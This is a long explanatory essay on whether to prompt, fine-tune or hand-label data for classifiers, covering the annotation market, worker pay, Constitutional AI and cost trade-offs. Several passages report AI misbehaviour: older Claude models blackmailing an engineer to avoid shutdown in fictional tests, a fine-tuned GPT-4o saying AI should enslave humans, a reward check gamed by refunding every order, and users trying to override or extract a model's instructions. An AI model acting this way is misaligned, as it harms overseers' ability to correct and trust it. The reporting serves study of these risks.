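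Besides the hundred examples, the researchers needed a human-labelled test set, which has 431 sentences for AI. They didn't compare DeepSeek's 2,000 labels with 2,000 human labels, so it isn't clear how much accuracy those would have added.

The routing company could copy this method with 100 of its agents' labels and a few thousand unlabelled messages. But if the large model sends every report of a crash during payment to billing, when under the guidelines it should go to technical support, BERT will learn the same mistake. If the large model also labels the test set, BERT will appear to get these messages right. People therefore have to label at least the test set.

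### When people reasonably disagree

So far this section has treated the experts' label as the right answer, but some tasks have no single right answer. If three out of five careful readers think a sentence in a news article is opinion and two think it is factual, labelling it opinion hides their disagreement. A single label from a model does the same, and running the model again won't recover the disagreement, since ChatGPT gave the same label on repeated runs up to 97% of the time.

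Wang and Li examined whether a model's probabilities are better. One of their datasets had 3,575 news sentences, each of which five people had classed as factual, opinion or mixed. They measured the distance between the people's votes and the model's output on a scale where 0 means identical:

| Model | Distance using its probabilities | Distance using its top label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.157 | 0.294 |
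| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.130 | 0.259 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.162 | 0.303 |

The probabilities were much closer to the votes, and also closer on hate speech, but by less. Among sentences a model labelled factual, those with a higher probability generally got more human votes for factual. The same was true of sentences labelled opinion, but not of those labelled mixed.

This doesn't mean that a model's probabilities can replace human annotators. A probability of 0.6 for "hostile" may mean that 60% of readers would find the message hostile, or that all of them would and the model has trouble with sarcasm. Wang and Li found that probabilities gave better statistical results than single labels in only five of nine cases without human correction, but in all nine with it. Keeping the probabilities costs nothing extra, and on the news and protest datasets it reduced the number of hand labels needed for the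 same precision by roughly 6% to 12%.

Another approach is to use several models as a group of annotators. *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds* (Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy, 2024) combined labels from four language models on five subjective tasks in four languages. The combined labels were substantially better than any single model's, but still worse than those from simple models trained on human labels. The four language models are now old. A group of models also isn't a sample of the public, and combining their labels preserves any mistakes they share.

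Baumann and colleagues found no significant link between agreement among human annotators and the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion from model labels. However, they had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, which makes a link hard to detect.

In the company's study of hostile complaints, disagreement between agents affects the hand-labelled sample most. Some agents will think a sarcastic thank-you is hostile and others won't, so if only one agent labels each of the 200 complaints, the corrected figure of 24% depends partly on who labels them. Having five agents label each complaint would take 1,000 judgements, or about 17 hours at a minute each. The company could then report how many complaints all five found hostile and how many they disagreed on.

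## Where did the demand for human annotation go?

In 2019 the routing company paid for 15,000 judgements, but with a prompt it needs only about 300 labels from its own staff. Some companies that sell human judgement are nonetheless growing extremely fast. Their main customers are the developers of the models that other companies prompt.

The developers who train language models buy an enormous amount of human work, but it is mostly different from the labelling that firms once needed for their own tasks, so the demand didn't simply move from those firms to the developers. For example, no developer is paying people to sort messages into the routing company's eight departments.

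### What the developers buy

Demand first moved to ranking models' answers, as with InstructGPT, and developers still buy such judgements. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes the newspaper's report on thousands of workers at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned contractor, who rate and moderate the output of Google's Gemini chatbot and AI search summaries.

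Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 data workers for The Verge, writes that chatbots trained on people's ratings became good at sounding clever but weren't reliable enough for much real work. His feature also appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Programming was the exception, because a computer can run code and check whether it works, so a model can make thousands of attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. A financial analysis has no such test, so developers began paying professionals to write a test for it.

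Some of these professionals write the ideal answer to a request, which the industry calls a golden output. Others write the reasoning that leads to it, in the style of a chatbot thinking to itself. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a version of this for mathematicians. The model attempts a problem, and the mathematician finds the first wrong line in its reasoning and corrects it. The model then tries again from that point. Reaching a sound solution usually takes up to three or four corrections, and other mathematicians on the platform then have to approve it.

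Developers also buy reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practise. *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* (Palazzolo) gives the examples of copies of Excel and of Salesforce, a program for managing customers. Suppose a task in one of these copies is to refund order 1182. When the model has finished, a short program checks the database and gives a reward of 1 if the order has a refund of the right amount and nothing else has changed, and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to read what the model did, but people still have to build the copy, invent the tasks and write the checks. A careless check can reward the wrong behaviour. If the program checked only order 1182, a model that refunded every order would also get a reward of 1.

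For office work, the environment needs documents as well as software. Dzieza describes projects at Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. In these projects, lawyers, consultants or bankers role-play a team in their own profession. Each team gets email accounts and calendars and produces a hundred or more files about an invented business, such as a mining company considering whether to build data centres. A second team uses the files to set problems that the model fails to solve, then writes ideal answers and marking criteria.

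### A rubric item and a class label

Those criteria make up a rubric. Suppose a lawyer invents this request: a client gave a supplier 45 days' notice to end a contract that requires 60, and wants a memo on where it stands. The lawyer's rubric might include these items:

| A good memo… | Points |
|---|---|
| states that the contract requires 60 days' notice | 3 |
| concludes that the client's notice was too short | 4 |
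| considers whether the supplier accepted the short notice anyway | 2 |
| recommends sending a new notice | 1 |

If wᵢ is the number of points for item i, and mᵢ is 1 when a memo meets the item and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

score = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

A memo that misses only the third item scores 8/10 = 0.8, which reinforcement learning can use as the reward. Each item turns part of a vague question (is this a good memo?) into a yes-or-no question that a reviewer or another model can answer.

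Almost anyone could write the first item by reading the contract. Writing the third requires knowing that a party who goes along with a breach can sometimes lose the right to object. A crowd worker wouldn't think of that item even after reading excellent guidelines.

To compare prices, we can use a task Dzieza reports that gave a retail specialist three and a half hours, and assume that it produces a rubric with 20 items. Dzieza mentions copywriting work advertised from $45 an hour, while PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offered civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour.

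| | One class label | One rubric item |
|---|---|---|
| The work | pick a department for a message | write down one thing a good answer must do |
| Who can do it | anyone who has read the guidelines | somebody who knows the profession |
| Time | 10 to 45 seconds | about 10 minutes |
| Pay | $0.10 | about $8 at $45 an hour, $70 at $400 |
| What it is used for | the answer to one message | scoring every answer to one request |

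The ten minutes include a share of the time spent on the request and the ideal answer. On these assumptions, an item costs between 80 and 700 times as much as a label, excluding review. An item is also used far more often than a label, because a model may write hundreds of answers to the same request during training, each of which must be scored.

A rubric, unlike a label for a billing message, can lose its value when a better model comes out, because developers sometimes want only requests that their current model gets wrong. One specialist spent three and a half hours trying to find such a request, and the search takes longer as models improve.

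Some of the old annotation procedure survives. Deutscher (2026), in *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*, reports that marking criteria can run to several pages. When two reviewers score the same response differently, Snorkel usually takes it as a sign that the criteria are inconsistent and revises them. The routing company's managers did much the same in 2019, when two annotators disagreed about the crash during payment.

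### The money

The Information, which saw Mercor's financial documents, reported in July 2026 that the company had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of the first-half revenue came from model developers. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Gross revenue includes the money that Mercor passes on to its contractors, so it's a good measure of how much customers spend, though a poor one of profit. The developers' share comes to about $559 million in six months, more than 370,000 times the $1,500 that the routing company originally spent on labels. It's hard to believe that ordinary companies used to spend most of this money on sorting messages, so much of it must be new demand.

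The business has probably grown since. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that customers were spending at a rate of $3 billion a year by the end of October 2026, up from $760 million at the end of 2025. These figures project spending over a short recent period to a full year, so they are not actual annual sales. Mercor also wants Chinese developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

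Snorkel is the best example of a move from one kind of customer to the other. Its founders developed labelling functions, which let a company replace thousands of hand labels with a few rules and so need fewer people. *This hot startup is now valued at $1 billion* (Vanian, 2021) described the firm as specialising in data labelling for businesses such as financial companies. In 2025 it stopped concentrating on software that customers used to make their own training data and began selling finished datasets, rubrics and environments. Tens of thousands of human experts now produce tasks for it.

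After the change, Snorkel's annualised revenue passed $375 million in September 2026, up from about $20 million a year earlier, according to 張 (2026), in *AI淘金熱！訓練數據需求引爆，Snorkel AI估值飆升至35億美元*. Some of that revenue comes from ordinary businesses and the US government, which are still customers alongside the leading AI developers.

張 also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that each leading developer spends about $1 billion a year on human training data. Alex Ratner, Snorkel's chief executive, expects all the data developers use to involve people and need automation for the foreseeable future. He has a commercial interest in this prediction because he sells both, but the rest of the evidence fits it.

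### Pay and sudden cancellations

Few people in this market earn $400 an hour. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks public job advertisements, put the median for maths and science work open to US residents at $90 an hour on 4 December 2026. For law, medicine and finance, the median ranged from $24 on one platform to $300 on another. Some of that gap must reflect different jobs, since the category covers work from bookkeeping to surgery.

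Annotators also can't tell from an advertised rate how many hours of work they will get, or which of those hours will be paid at that rate. On the maths platform that Reboot describes, the advertised $50 an hour applied only to writing problems. Half of the assigned tasks were reviews of other people's problems, at $25 an hour, so a mathematician who split their time equally between the two would average $37.50. If the model solved a problem quickly, the platform judged it too easy and paid nothing for it.

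Projects can stop at any moment. A writer whom Dzieza calls Katya in his feature had lost her marketing work to AI. Mercor hired her to write requests, ideal answers and rubrics, and she enjoyed it. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor said it was over. She had been saving for the deposit on a flat. A later project offered her $8 an hour less for harder work of the same kind.

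The screenwriter whose essay Longreads (2026) excerpted lost seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor told her that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change". Her experience doesn't seem unusual. In November 2025 Mercor ended a large project for Meta that employed thousands of people, and Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* reports that it then offered some of them similar work for less money.

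Part of the cause is that there are few customers. When 91% of a company's revenue comes from model developers, a change of plan at one of them can end thousands of people's work in a day. Developers also stop needing a particular kind of data once their models have learned the skill. The routing company's annotators had no more job security, but they mostly did small tasks on the side, whereas many of the new workers treat the job as a profession or need it to pay the rent.

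Almost everyone Dzieza interviewed said that as a project went on, the requirements grew while the time limits and the pay shrank. The retail specialist's limit fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. Mercor tracks working time with software that records what people do on their computers. A television writer switched it off and worked unpaid so that he would look fast enough. The retail specialist switched it off too, and asked ChatGPT and Copilot how to write a request they would fail at. Relying on chatbots is a problem for the buyers, who are paying for expertise that didn't come from one.

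These interviews cover only a few dozen people, while Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. People with a grievance may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the findings of a wider survey, led by Tim Newman and cited by Futurism, are equally bleak. About 86% of data workers had struggled to pay their bills in the previous year, and nearly a quarter relied on public assistance. The survey covers data workers in general, so it doesn't show whether lawyers who write rubrics do better than people who rate search summaries.

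### What happened to ordinary crowd work?

There are no good figures on where the demand for human annotation went. Amazon doesn't publish the number of tasks on Mechanical Turk, and a company that replaces its annotators with a prompt has no reason to announce it.

Each project very probably needed fewer labels. The routing company went from 5,000 labelled messages to 300, a fall of 94%. But when projects are cheaper, companies run more of them. If the company tries twenty ideas that it couldn't have afforded to label data for before, and makes a gold set of 300 messages for each, it ends up with 6,000 labelled messages, compared with 5,000 in 2019. Its own agents would do the labelling, so the crowd workers would lose the work even though the total had gone up.

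Revenue at Appen, an Australian company that sold labels from a crowd of about a million people, fell by about 30% in 2023, to $273 million. The decline is at least partly due to customers changing supplier, though it is sometimes cited as proof that demand collapsed. Appen depended on a handful of large technology companies, not on firms with a few thousand messages to sort. Google was one of those customers and has since dropped Appen, but the passage that Casilli quotes shows Google buying ratings from GlobalLogic and Accenture instead.

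Not all the work has become expert work. The GlobalLogic raters had to finish dozens of tasks a day, with ten minutes for each, and one said the pressure gave her panic attacks. The evidence supports a large rise in developers' spending on human data. Spending elsewhere may have fallen by a similar amount, but nobody has measured it.

### Written principles in place of labels

As this market grew, developers were also finding ways to use less human annotation. The best known is Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in December 2022. Until then, Anthropic had paid people to compare responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Constitutional AI kept the human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harmlessness with a model's own judgements, based on a short list of written principles called the constitution.

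The first half of the method produces examples to imitate:

1. A model that people have trained only to be helpful receives a request that tries to provoke a harmful answer, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. It helpfully names an app.
2. The researchers pick one of 16 principles at random and ask the model to criticise its answer by that principle. It points out that this would invade the neighbour's privacy.
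3. They ask it to rewrite the answer accordingly, and repeat the criticism and rewriting with other principles.
4. They fine-tune a pre-trained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

In the second half, a model replaces the contractors who compared responses. The newly tuned model generates two answers, A and B, to each harmful request. The researchers give both answers and a principle to another model and ask which answer fits the principle better. They take that model's probabilities for "A" and "B" and rescale them to add up to 1, just as the routing company did with its departments. If A gets 0.36 and B gets 0.54 (invented numbers), the label is 0.40 for A and 0.60 for B.

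A reward model then learns from these labels. With p as the label for A, and d as the score it gives A minus the score it gives B, training reduces

loss = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d)

When p is 1, this is the loss InstructGPT used for a human choice. When p is 0.40, the loss is lowest when σ(d) is also 0.40, so the reward model learns that B is only slightly better. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual.

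Bai and colleagues used about 183,000 of these machine-made comparisons and about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. Crowd workers judged the Constitutional AI model less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels, and about as helpful. It was also less evasive and tended to explain why it wouldn't help. Too much training made it preachy and led it to add stock reassurances to many answers.

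The method removed one large category of labels but still relied on people, who wrote the principles and about 42,000 of the harmful requests, supplied the helpfulness labels, and judged the result. This resembles the routing company's arrangement after 2022, in which people write the rules and check a sample while a model makes most of the individual judgements. The approach works best when developers can put what they want into words. A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" draws on ideas found throughout a model's training text, but "write what a good contracts lawyer would write" leaves out most of what the lawyer knows.

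### Training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), more recent work at Anthropic, examines what this kind of model-written data should contain. It studies fictional situations in which older Claude models sometimes seriously misbehaved, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down.

Researchers first had Claude generate situations much like the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on answers in which the model also reasoned about its ethics and values cut the rate to about 3%.

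In their best dataset, Claude advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, and is never itself put in a situation resembling the test. Training on 3 million tokens of this data reduced misbehaviour to roughly 1%, as did training on about 85 million tokens of situations that resembled the test. Claude drafted the dilemmas and the advice, then rewrote the advice to fit the relevant part of its constitution, which by 2026 was a long description of how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why. Without that rewrite, the rate was 19%.

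Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Similarly, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training could end up with different values, depending on which description of their intended character they had been trained on beforehand.

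A transcript of good behaviour is a bit like a class label, since it records the right answer to one case without stating the rule. The documents are more like annotation guidelines, which state the rule, and that may be why they generalised better. Training on situations like the test lowered the score on that test but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so the lower score was misleading.

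Developers can't yet count on writing good guidelines once and then no longer collecting data. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works at Anthropic too, and was writing seven months after the encouraging results, which came from older models and a few kinds of fictional dilemma. If training mostly fixes behaviour in the situations it covers, somebody has to think of, describe and check the new situations that come with each new use of a model.

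## How should a team choose between prompting, fine-tuning and annotation?

Most teams that build agents on language models do not change the models' weights. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed the builders of 20 agents, which are systems that use a language model to work through a task in several steps. One agent prepares requests for insurance approval by looking up a patient's cover, reviewing whether the treatment is necessary and identifying risks. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models as the models' developers supplied them. Five used fine-tuning, but three of those did so only for clients with suitable data and enough to gain. The remaining team, which worked on scientific discovery, used models trained by reinforcement learning.

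Two of the teams that didn't train said that existing models already met their needs. Others said that training took a lot of work, which they would have to repeat whenever the underlying model changed. They rarely worried about the price of running a large model, because it was tiny compared with the pay of the doctors or engineers whose time the model saved.

Speed was a better reason to fine-tune. Four of the agents had a strict limit on response time, and three of those used fine-tuned models, while the fourth used a hosted model with techniques such as caching. Four cases can't prove much. Most teams also don't face this problem, since two thirds of respondents to a separate survey by Pan and colleagues could wait minutes or longer for a response.

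These figures are for agents. A survey of text classifiers might come out differently, because labels for a question like "which department?" are much easier to collect than labels for a ten-step task. The interviews also started with people the researchers knew, and they ended in November 2025. I'm more worried by the finding that 15 of the 20 teams had no fixed set of test cases with expected answers, because without one a team can't really tell whether training would help.

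### OpenAI stops selling fine-tuning

For several years, OpenAI let customers upload examples and fine-tune its models without help from its staff. On 7 May 2026 it closed this service to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it closed it to those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs.

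OpenAI's decision to shut down self-serve fine-tuning was quite a reversal. In 2025, its guide for businesses had compared a GPT model to an off-the-rack suit and fine-tuning to having the suit tailored (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). In the email announcing the shutdown, OpenAI told developers that newer models were much better at following instructions and formats, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster".

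The explanation is plausible, since much early fine-tuning was done to get answers in the right format, and a one-sentence instruction can now do that. But developers suggested other reasons in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. One suspected that the company was short of graphics processors. Another pointed out that customers could fine-tune only versions of GPT-4.1 on examples, and only o4-mini by reinforcement learning. If so, demand may have fallen partly because people preferred prompting a new model to fine-tuning an old one, which doesn't show how well a fine-tuned new model would have done.

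The blog post *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* offers a more suspicious explanation. It argues that the big developers increasingly train models to work in their own harnesses, which makes the models awkward to use in anyone else's. A harness is the software that supplies a model's instructions and tools and handles its outputs. Customers could once use fine-tuning to train that behaviour out. Without it, they get a less adaptable product, which may be more reliable but is harder to leave. Outsiders have no usage figures to test any of these theories.

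Fine-tuning is still available despite one company's withdrawal. Google offers it for Gemini and Amazon for Claude, and anyone can train an adapter for an open model. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, a firm that sells monitoring tools, as saying that the market has split. A few companies with their own machine-learning teams, such as the coding firms Cursor and Cognition, train more than ever, while everyone else improves the prompts, tools and tests around a model. Arize and Tessl, which published the article, both sell to the second group, so they have reason to like this account, but it does fit what Pan and colleagues found.

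Companies with one huge, steady task are the most likely to train their own model. *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports that Intercom, which makes customer-service software, was spending $250,000 a month on GPT for one summarisation task until it switched to a fine-tuned Qwen model with 14 billion weights. At that price, it's worth hiring several people to work on the problem.

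### Airbnb's benchmark

Airbnb has published the most useful recent comparison from a working system. *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* (Gibson and Elmalaha, November 2026) describes a classifier that checks whether content breaks the company's rules on honest pricing. The classifier handles thousands of items a minute and has to return a score within 200 milliseconds, because the user is waiting to publish.

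They started with a small open model from Google, Gemma4-E2B, which has 2 billion effective weights, and fine-tuned it on hundreds of thousands of Airbnb's own examples. They then tested it on 10,000 others, against prompted models that got instructions of about 400 words:

| Model | F1 | Typical response time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E2B, prompted | 0.563 | not stated |
| Gemma4-E2B, fine-tuned | 0.902 | 35 ms |
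| GPT-6.1 Sol, prompted | about 0.88 | about 900 ms |

The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol comes from its precision of 0.82 (the share of flagged items that really broke the rules) and its recall of 0.96 (the share of rule-breaking items that it flagged):

F1 = 2 × 0.82 × 0.96 / (0.82 + 0.96) ≈ 0.88

The tuned model was slightly ahead of a far larger one until Gibson and Elmalaha expanded the instructions in the prompt to 2,700 words, with worked examples and common false alarms. The hosted generative models then gained one to three points and roughly matched the tuned one. Training had made a cheap, fast model about as good as an expensive, slow one with a detailed prompt.

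Airbnb's 200-millisecond limit rules out GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which took over four times that long on a typical item and several seconds on the slowest. The tuned model returned 99% of its scores within about 85 milliseconds. Jev, the typed decision model from the section on label budgets, was the most accurate of the models that could answer in under 100 milliseconds without training, but it was still much less accurate than the tuned model. Longer prompts helped the fast models only modestly.

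The tuned model also returns a probability, so Airbnb can choose how high it must be before an item is blocked. If 1,000 items in a large batch broke the rules, a system with GPT-6.1 Sol's precision and recall would catch 960 of them and also block about 210 legitimate ones. If that's too many, a team using the tuned model can raise the threshold to block fewer legitimate items, though it will miss a few more bad ones. A team using a prompt has to reword it, and the new wording may not have the same effect.

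Airbnb tested a system it had built with an internal tool, using its own private data, and some of the choices favoured that system. For models that return a score, Gibson and Elmalaha tried many thresholds on the test set and reported the best F1, while they judged each generative model on its single verdict. The tuned model had also learned from Airbnb's labels, including any unwritten habits of its reviewers. But the cost comparison assumed a bigger discount for repeated text than the hosted models got in practice, which made them look cheaper than they were and so biased the comparison against Airbnb's conclusion.

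Which option is cheaper depends almost entirely on the volume of requests. Airbnb rents a graphics processor (GPU) to run the tuned model and pays the same whether it is busy or idle, while hosted frontier models are billed per call. The frontier models cost about a hundred times as much as one GPU at thousands of requests a minute, but were cheaper below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute.

Thirty messages a minute comes to 1.3 million a month. If the routing company gets 100,000 a month, or about 2.3 a minute, a dedicated GPU would sit idle nearly all day. The company could avoid this by using a smaller model. Valdes Gonzalez ran his BERT-sized classifiers on a shared cloud service and found them ten to a hundred times cheaper and faster than prompting GPT-4o or Claude, although he measured them under steady use.

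### The break-even sum

Airbnb's figures cover the cost of running the models. A company deciding whether to train also has to pay for labels and engineers. The number of calls needed to recover that money is

N = F / (c₁ − c₂)

where F is the fixed cost of training, c₁ is the cost of a prompted call and c₂ is the cost of a call to the trained model. Suppose the routing company pays $1,500 for labels, as in 2019, and $3,500 for engineering, and saves $0.002 on each call. It gets its money back after 5,000 / 0.002 = 2.5 million calls, or 25 months at 100,000 messages a month.

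A saving of $0.002 is what you get by replacing a 1,000-token prompt at $2 per million tokens. GPT-4.1 had that price in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, and the same list shows how much depends on the model you compare with:

| What the company would otherwise pay for | Saving per call | Calls needed to recover $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 at full price | $0.002 | 2.5 million |
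| GPT-4.1, with 800 of the 1,000 tokens discounted as repeated text | $0.0008 | 6.25 million |
| GPT-5-nano at full price | $0.00005 | 100 million |

These sums leave out the cost of running the trained model. They also leave out the prompted model's output, which is a word or two unless the model reasons first. Even so, a team unhappy with its bill should probably try a cheaper model before training one. If GPT-5-nano had sorted the messages well enough, training would have taken 83 years to pay off.

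The trained model also needs upkeep. If relabelling and retraining cost $1,000 a year, the company saves $1,400 a year instead of $2,400, and it takes more than three and a half years to recover its upfront cost.

Prices change within that time. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on a set of benchmarks has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a hard science test. Scoring 75% on it cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

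Suppose the company's prompted alternative gets cheaper at this rate. In the first quarter, training saves it 300,000 × $0.002 = $600. In the second quarter the saving is 53% of that, or $318, then $169, then $89. However long the company waits, the total can't exceed

600 / 0.47 ≈ $1,277

and it never recovers the $5,000. To do so it would need a first-quarter saving of at least 0.47 × 5,000 = $2,350, which means about 390,000 messages a month from the start.

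That is probably too pessimistic about training. Epoch AI's benchmarks cover maths, science and games, not sorting complaints. A company gets the lower price only by moving to a newer model, and it has to retest its prompt each time. New models can also use more tokens. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warns that GPT-6 Luna is cheaper per token than the models it replaces but reasons by default, which can raise the bill. Still, assuming today's price for the next three years will nearly always make training look better than it is.

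For many teams, the cost of mistakes matters more than any of this. If a misrouted message wastes a dollar of an agent's time, each percentage point of accuracy is worth a cent a message, five times the saving on computing. The formula becomes

N = F / (c₁ − c₂ + m(e₁ − e₂))

where e₁ and e₂ are the error rates of the prompted and trained models and m is the cost of a mistake. If the trained model is two points more accurate, the company saves $0.022 a message and recovers its $5,000 after about 227,000 messages, in a little over two months. If the *prompt* is two points more accurate, training loses money on every message. So the company should measure accuracy before it argues about token prices, although telling two systems apart by two points may take well over a thousand labelled messages.

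### Rules that change

These calculations assume that the task stays the same. In content moderation, for example, the rules change whenever people find a new way to misbehave.

Moderators have traditionally labelled thousands of posts under a written policy, then trained a classifier on the labelled posts without showing it the policy. In October 2025 OpenAI released two open models that take the user's policy as input along with the text, and reason about how the policy applies before giving a verdict (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). A gaming forum, for example, could write its own policy on posts about cheating and change it the same afternoon without retraining the model.

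OpenAI recommends this approach for new or fast-changing harms, subtle subjects, platforms with too few examples to train on, and cases where an explained answer matters more than a quick one. It also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports respectable scores. On OpenAI's older public moderation test, the 120b model had an F1 score of 82.9%, compared with 79.8% for GPT-5 with reasoning. On a test built from chatbot users' messages, GPT-5 was ahead by 81.0% to 79.3%. When the models had to apply several policies at once, the 120b model classified only 46.3% of texts correctly, but a single mistake on any policy made the whole text count as wrong. A model that was 90% accurate on each of seven policies, with unrelated errors,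 would score 48%.

OpenAI fine-tuned these models to follow policies. It built the internal version by rewarding a model for matching experts' judgements. People still labelled examples, but the labels taught the model to apply policies in general rather than a single policy. Instruction tuning had similarly used labelled examples to teach models to follow instructions for tasks in general.

Running a reasoning model on every post is too slow and expensive even for OpenAI, which used up to 16% of its computing for safety reasoning in some recent launches. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, a small classifier first picks out texts that might be relevant, and only those go to the reasoning model. False alarms are acceptable because the reasoning model will review them, but any relevant text the classifier misses never reaches that model.

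The routing company's rules change more slowly, but the same calculation applies. Suppose it decides that crashes during payment should go to billing after all. If it uses a prompt, somebody only has to edit a sentence and rerun the gold set. Updating a trained classifier means relabelling 1,000 messages, which costs $300 at thirty cents each, and having an engineer retrain and test the model. A company that does this every month will have rebuilt its classifier two dozen times before the original 25-month break-even date, and the added costs will have pushed that date much later.

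### When the model goes away

When a provider shuts down a hosted model, the versions fine-tuned from it are shut down too. On 14 January 2027 OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both, along with everything customers have fine-tuned from them. It had already scheduled the shutdown of fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano for 23 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

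Customers learned of the January date on 14 October, three months ahead. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. Digital Matters notes that the announcement gave no reason for the shorter notice and that these customers have no OpenAI model left to retrain on. In the spring, a developer with a tuned GPT-4.1 mini had asked on the forum whether the money spent on tuning would be wasted. Most of it would be, although the examples could still be used to train an open model.

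Prompted systems also have to move to new models, which isn't always easy. The suggested replacement, GPT-6 Luna, can be slower because it reasons before answering, and it can break older plugins that expect the model to call other software in a certain way. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running alongside new ones because upgrades disrupted its agent. But a company with a prompt and a gold set can run the replacement on its 200 test messages in an afternoon and see what went wrong.

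A provider may change a hosted model's behaviour or price, but a company that downloads an open model can keep using the same copy. Valdes Gonzalez makes this control part of his case for small trained classifiers, because their owner can save every version, return to an old one and reproduce a past decision. If a customer complains in 2028 about a claim that the company's software rejected in 2026, the company can run the same software again. He also mentions privacy, since customers' messages stay on the company's own systems.

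These are good arguments for running your own model, whether you train it or prompt it. A company can prompt an open model on its own machine and keep the weights and the data. Three of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues studied used open models, because they had high volumes or because regulations stopped them from sharing data. Others sent medical records to a hosted model under a contract that barred the provider from training on them.

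Fine-tuning can make privacy harder to protect. A team can write a prompt without using customers' messages, but if it fine-tunes a model on them, deleting a message from the archive doesn't remove its effect on the weights. Airbnb used only examples with identifying details removed, from users who hadn't opted out of AI training. A company needs a rule like this before it collects the data, because applying one later may mean training the model again.

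### Side effects of training

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change how it behaves on other tasks, and the test for the narrow task won't reveal this. OpenAI's report on gpt-oss-safeguard gives unusually full before-and-after figures, because OpenAI checked what would happen if somebody used these classifiers as chatbots, against its advice. These are some of the results for the larger model, where 1 is perfect:

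| Behaviour | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys a developer's ban on a phrase when a user tries to trick it | 0.909 | 0.789 |
| Resists a user's attempt to override its instructions | 0.780 | 0.728 |
| Avoids unsafe replies about the intention to self-harm | 0.950 | 0.864 |
| Keeps its system instructions secret | 0.832 | 0.993 |
| Avoids stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information | 0.87 | 0.93 |

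Fine-tuning made some behaviour worse and some better, with no obvious pattern. OpenAI says the tuned models did about as well as the originals on most kinds of unsafe request but tended to do worse when instructions conflicted, and it doesn't yet know why. A company with a few thousand examples is unlikely to predict these changes if the model's developers can't.

Bad training data can have much worse effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes without warning the user. Asked about unrelated matters, the tuned model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a chosen set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for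 a computer security class, so the model had apparently learned something about what sort of assistant it was, as well as how to write bad code.

The routing company can mostly ignore this risk if it trains BERT, because the model can only produce eight scores. It may misroute a message, but it can't write anything insulting. The risk grows if the company tunes a generative model and then also uses it to draft replies, because it then needs to test the replies as well as the routing.

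### Deciding in order

Annotation isn't really a third choice beside prompting and training, because both need labelled data, in different amounts. A team should find out whether it needs more before it pays for any. It can do this in order, starting with the cheapest steps:

1. **Write the guidelines and label a gold set.** A few hundred messages are enough to start, and two people should label at least some of them. If they disagree often, rewrite the guidelines first, since neither a prompt nor a trained model can settle an argument that the staff haven't settled.
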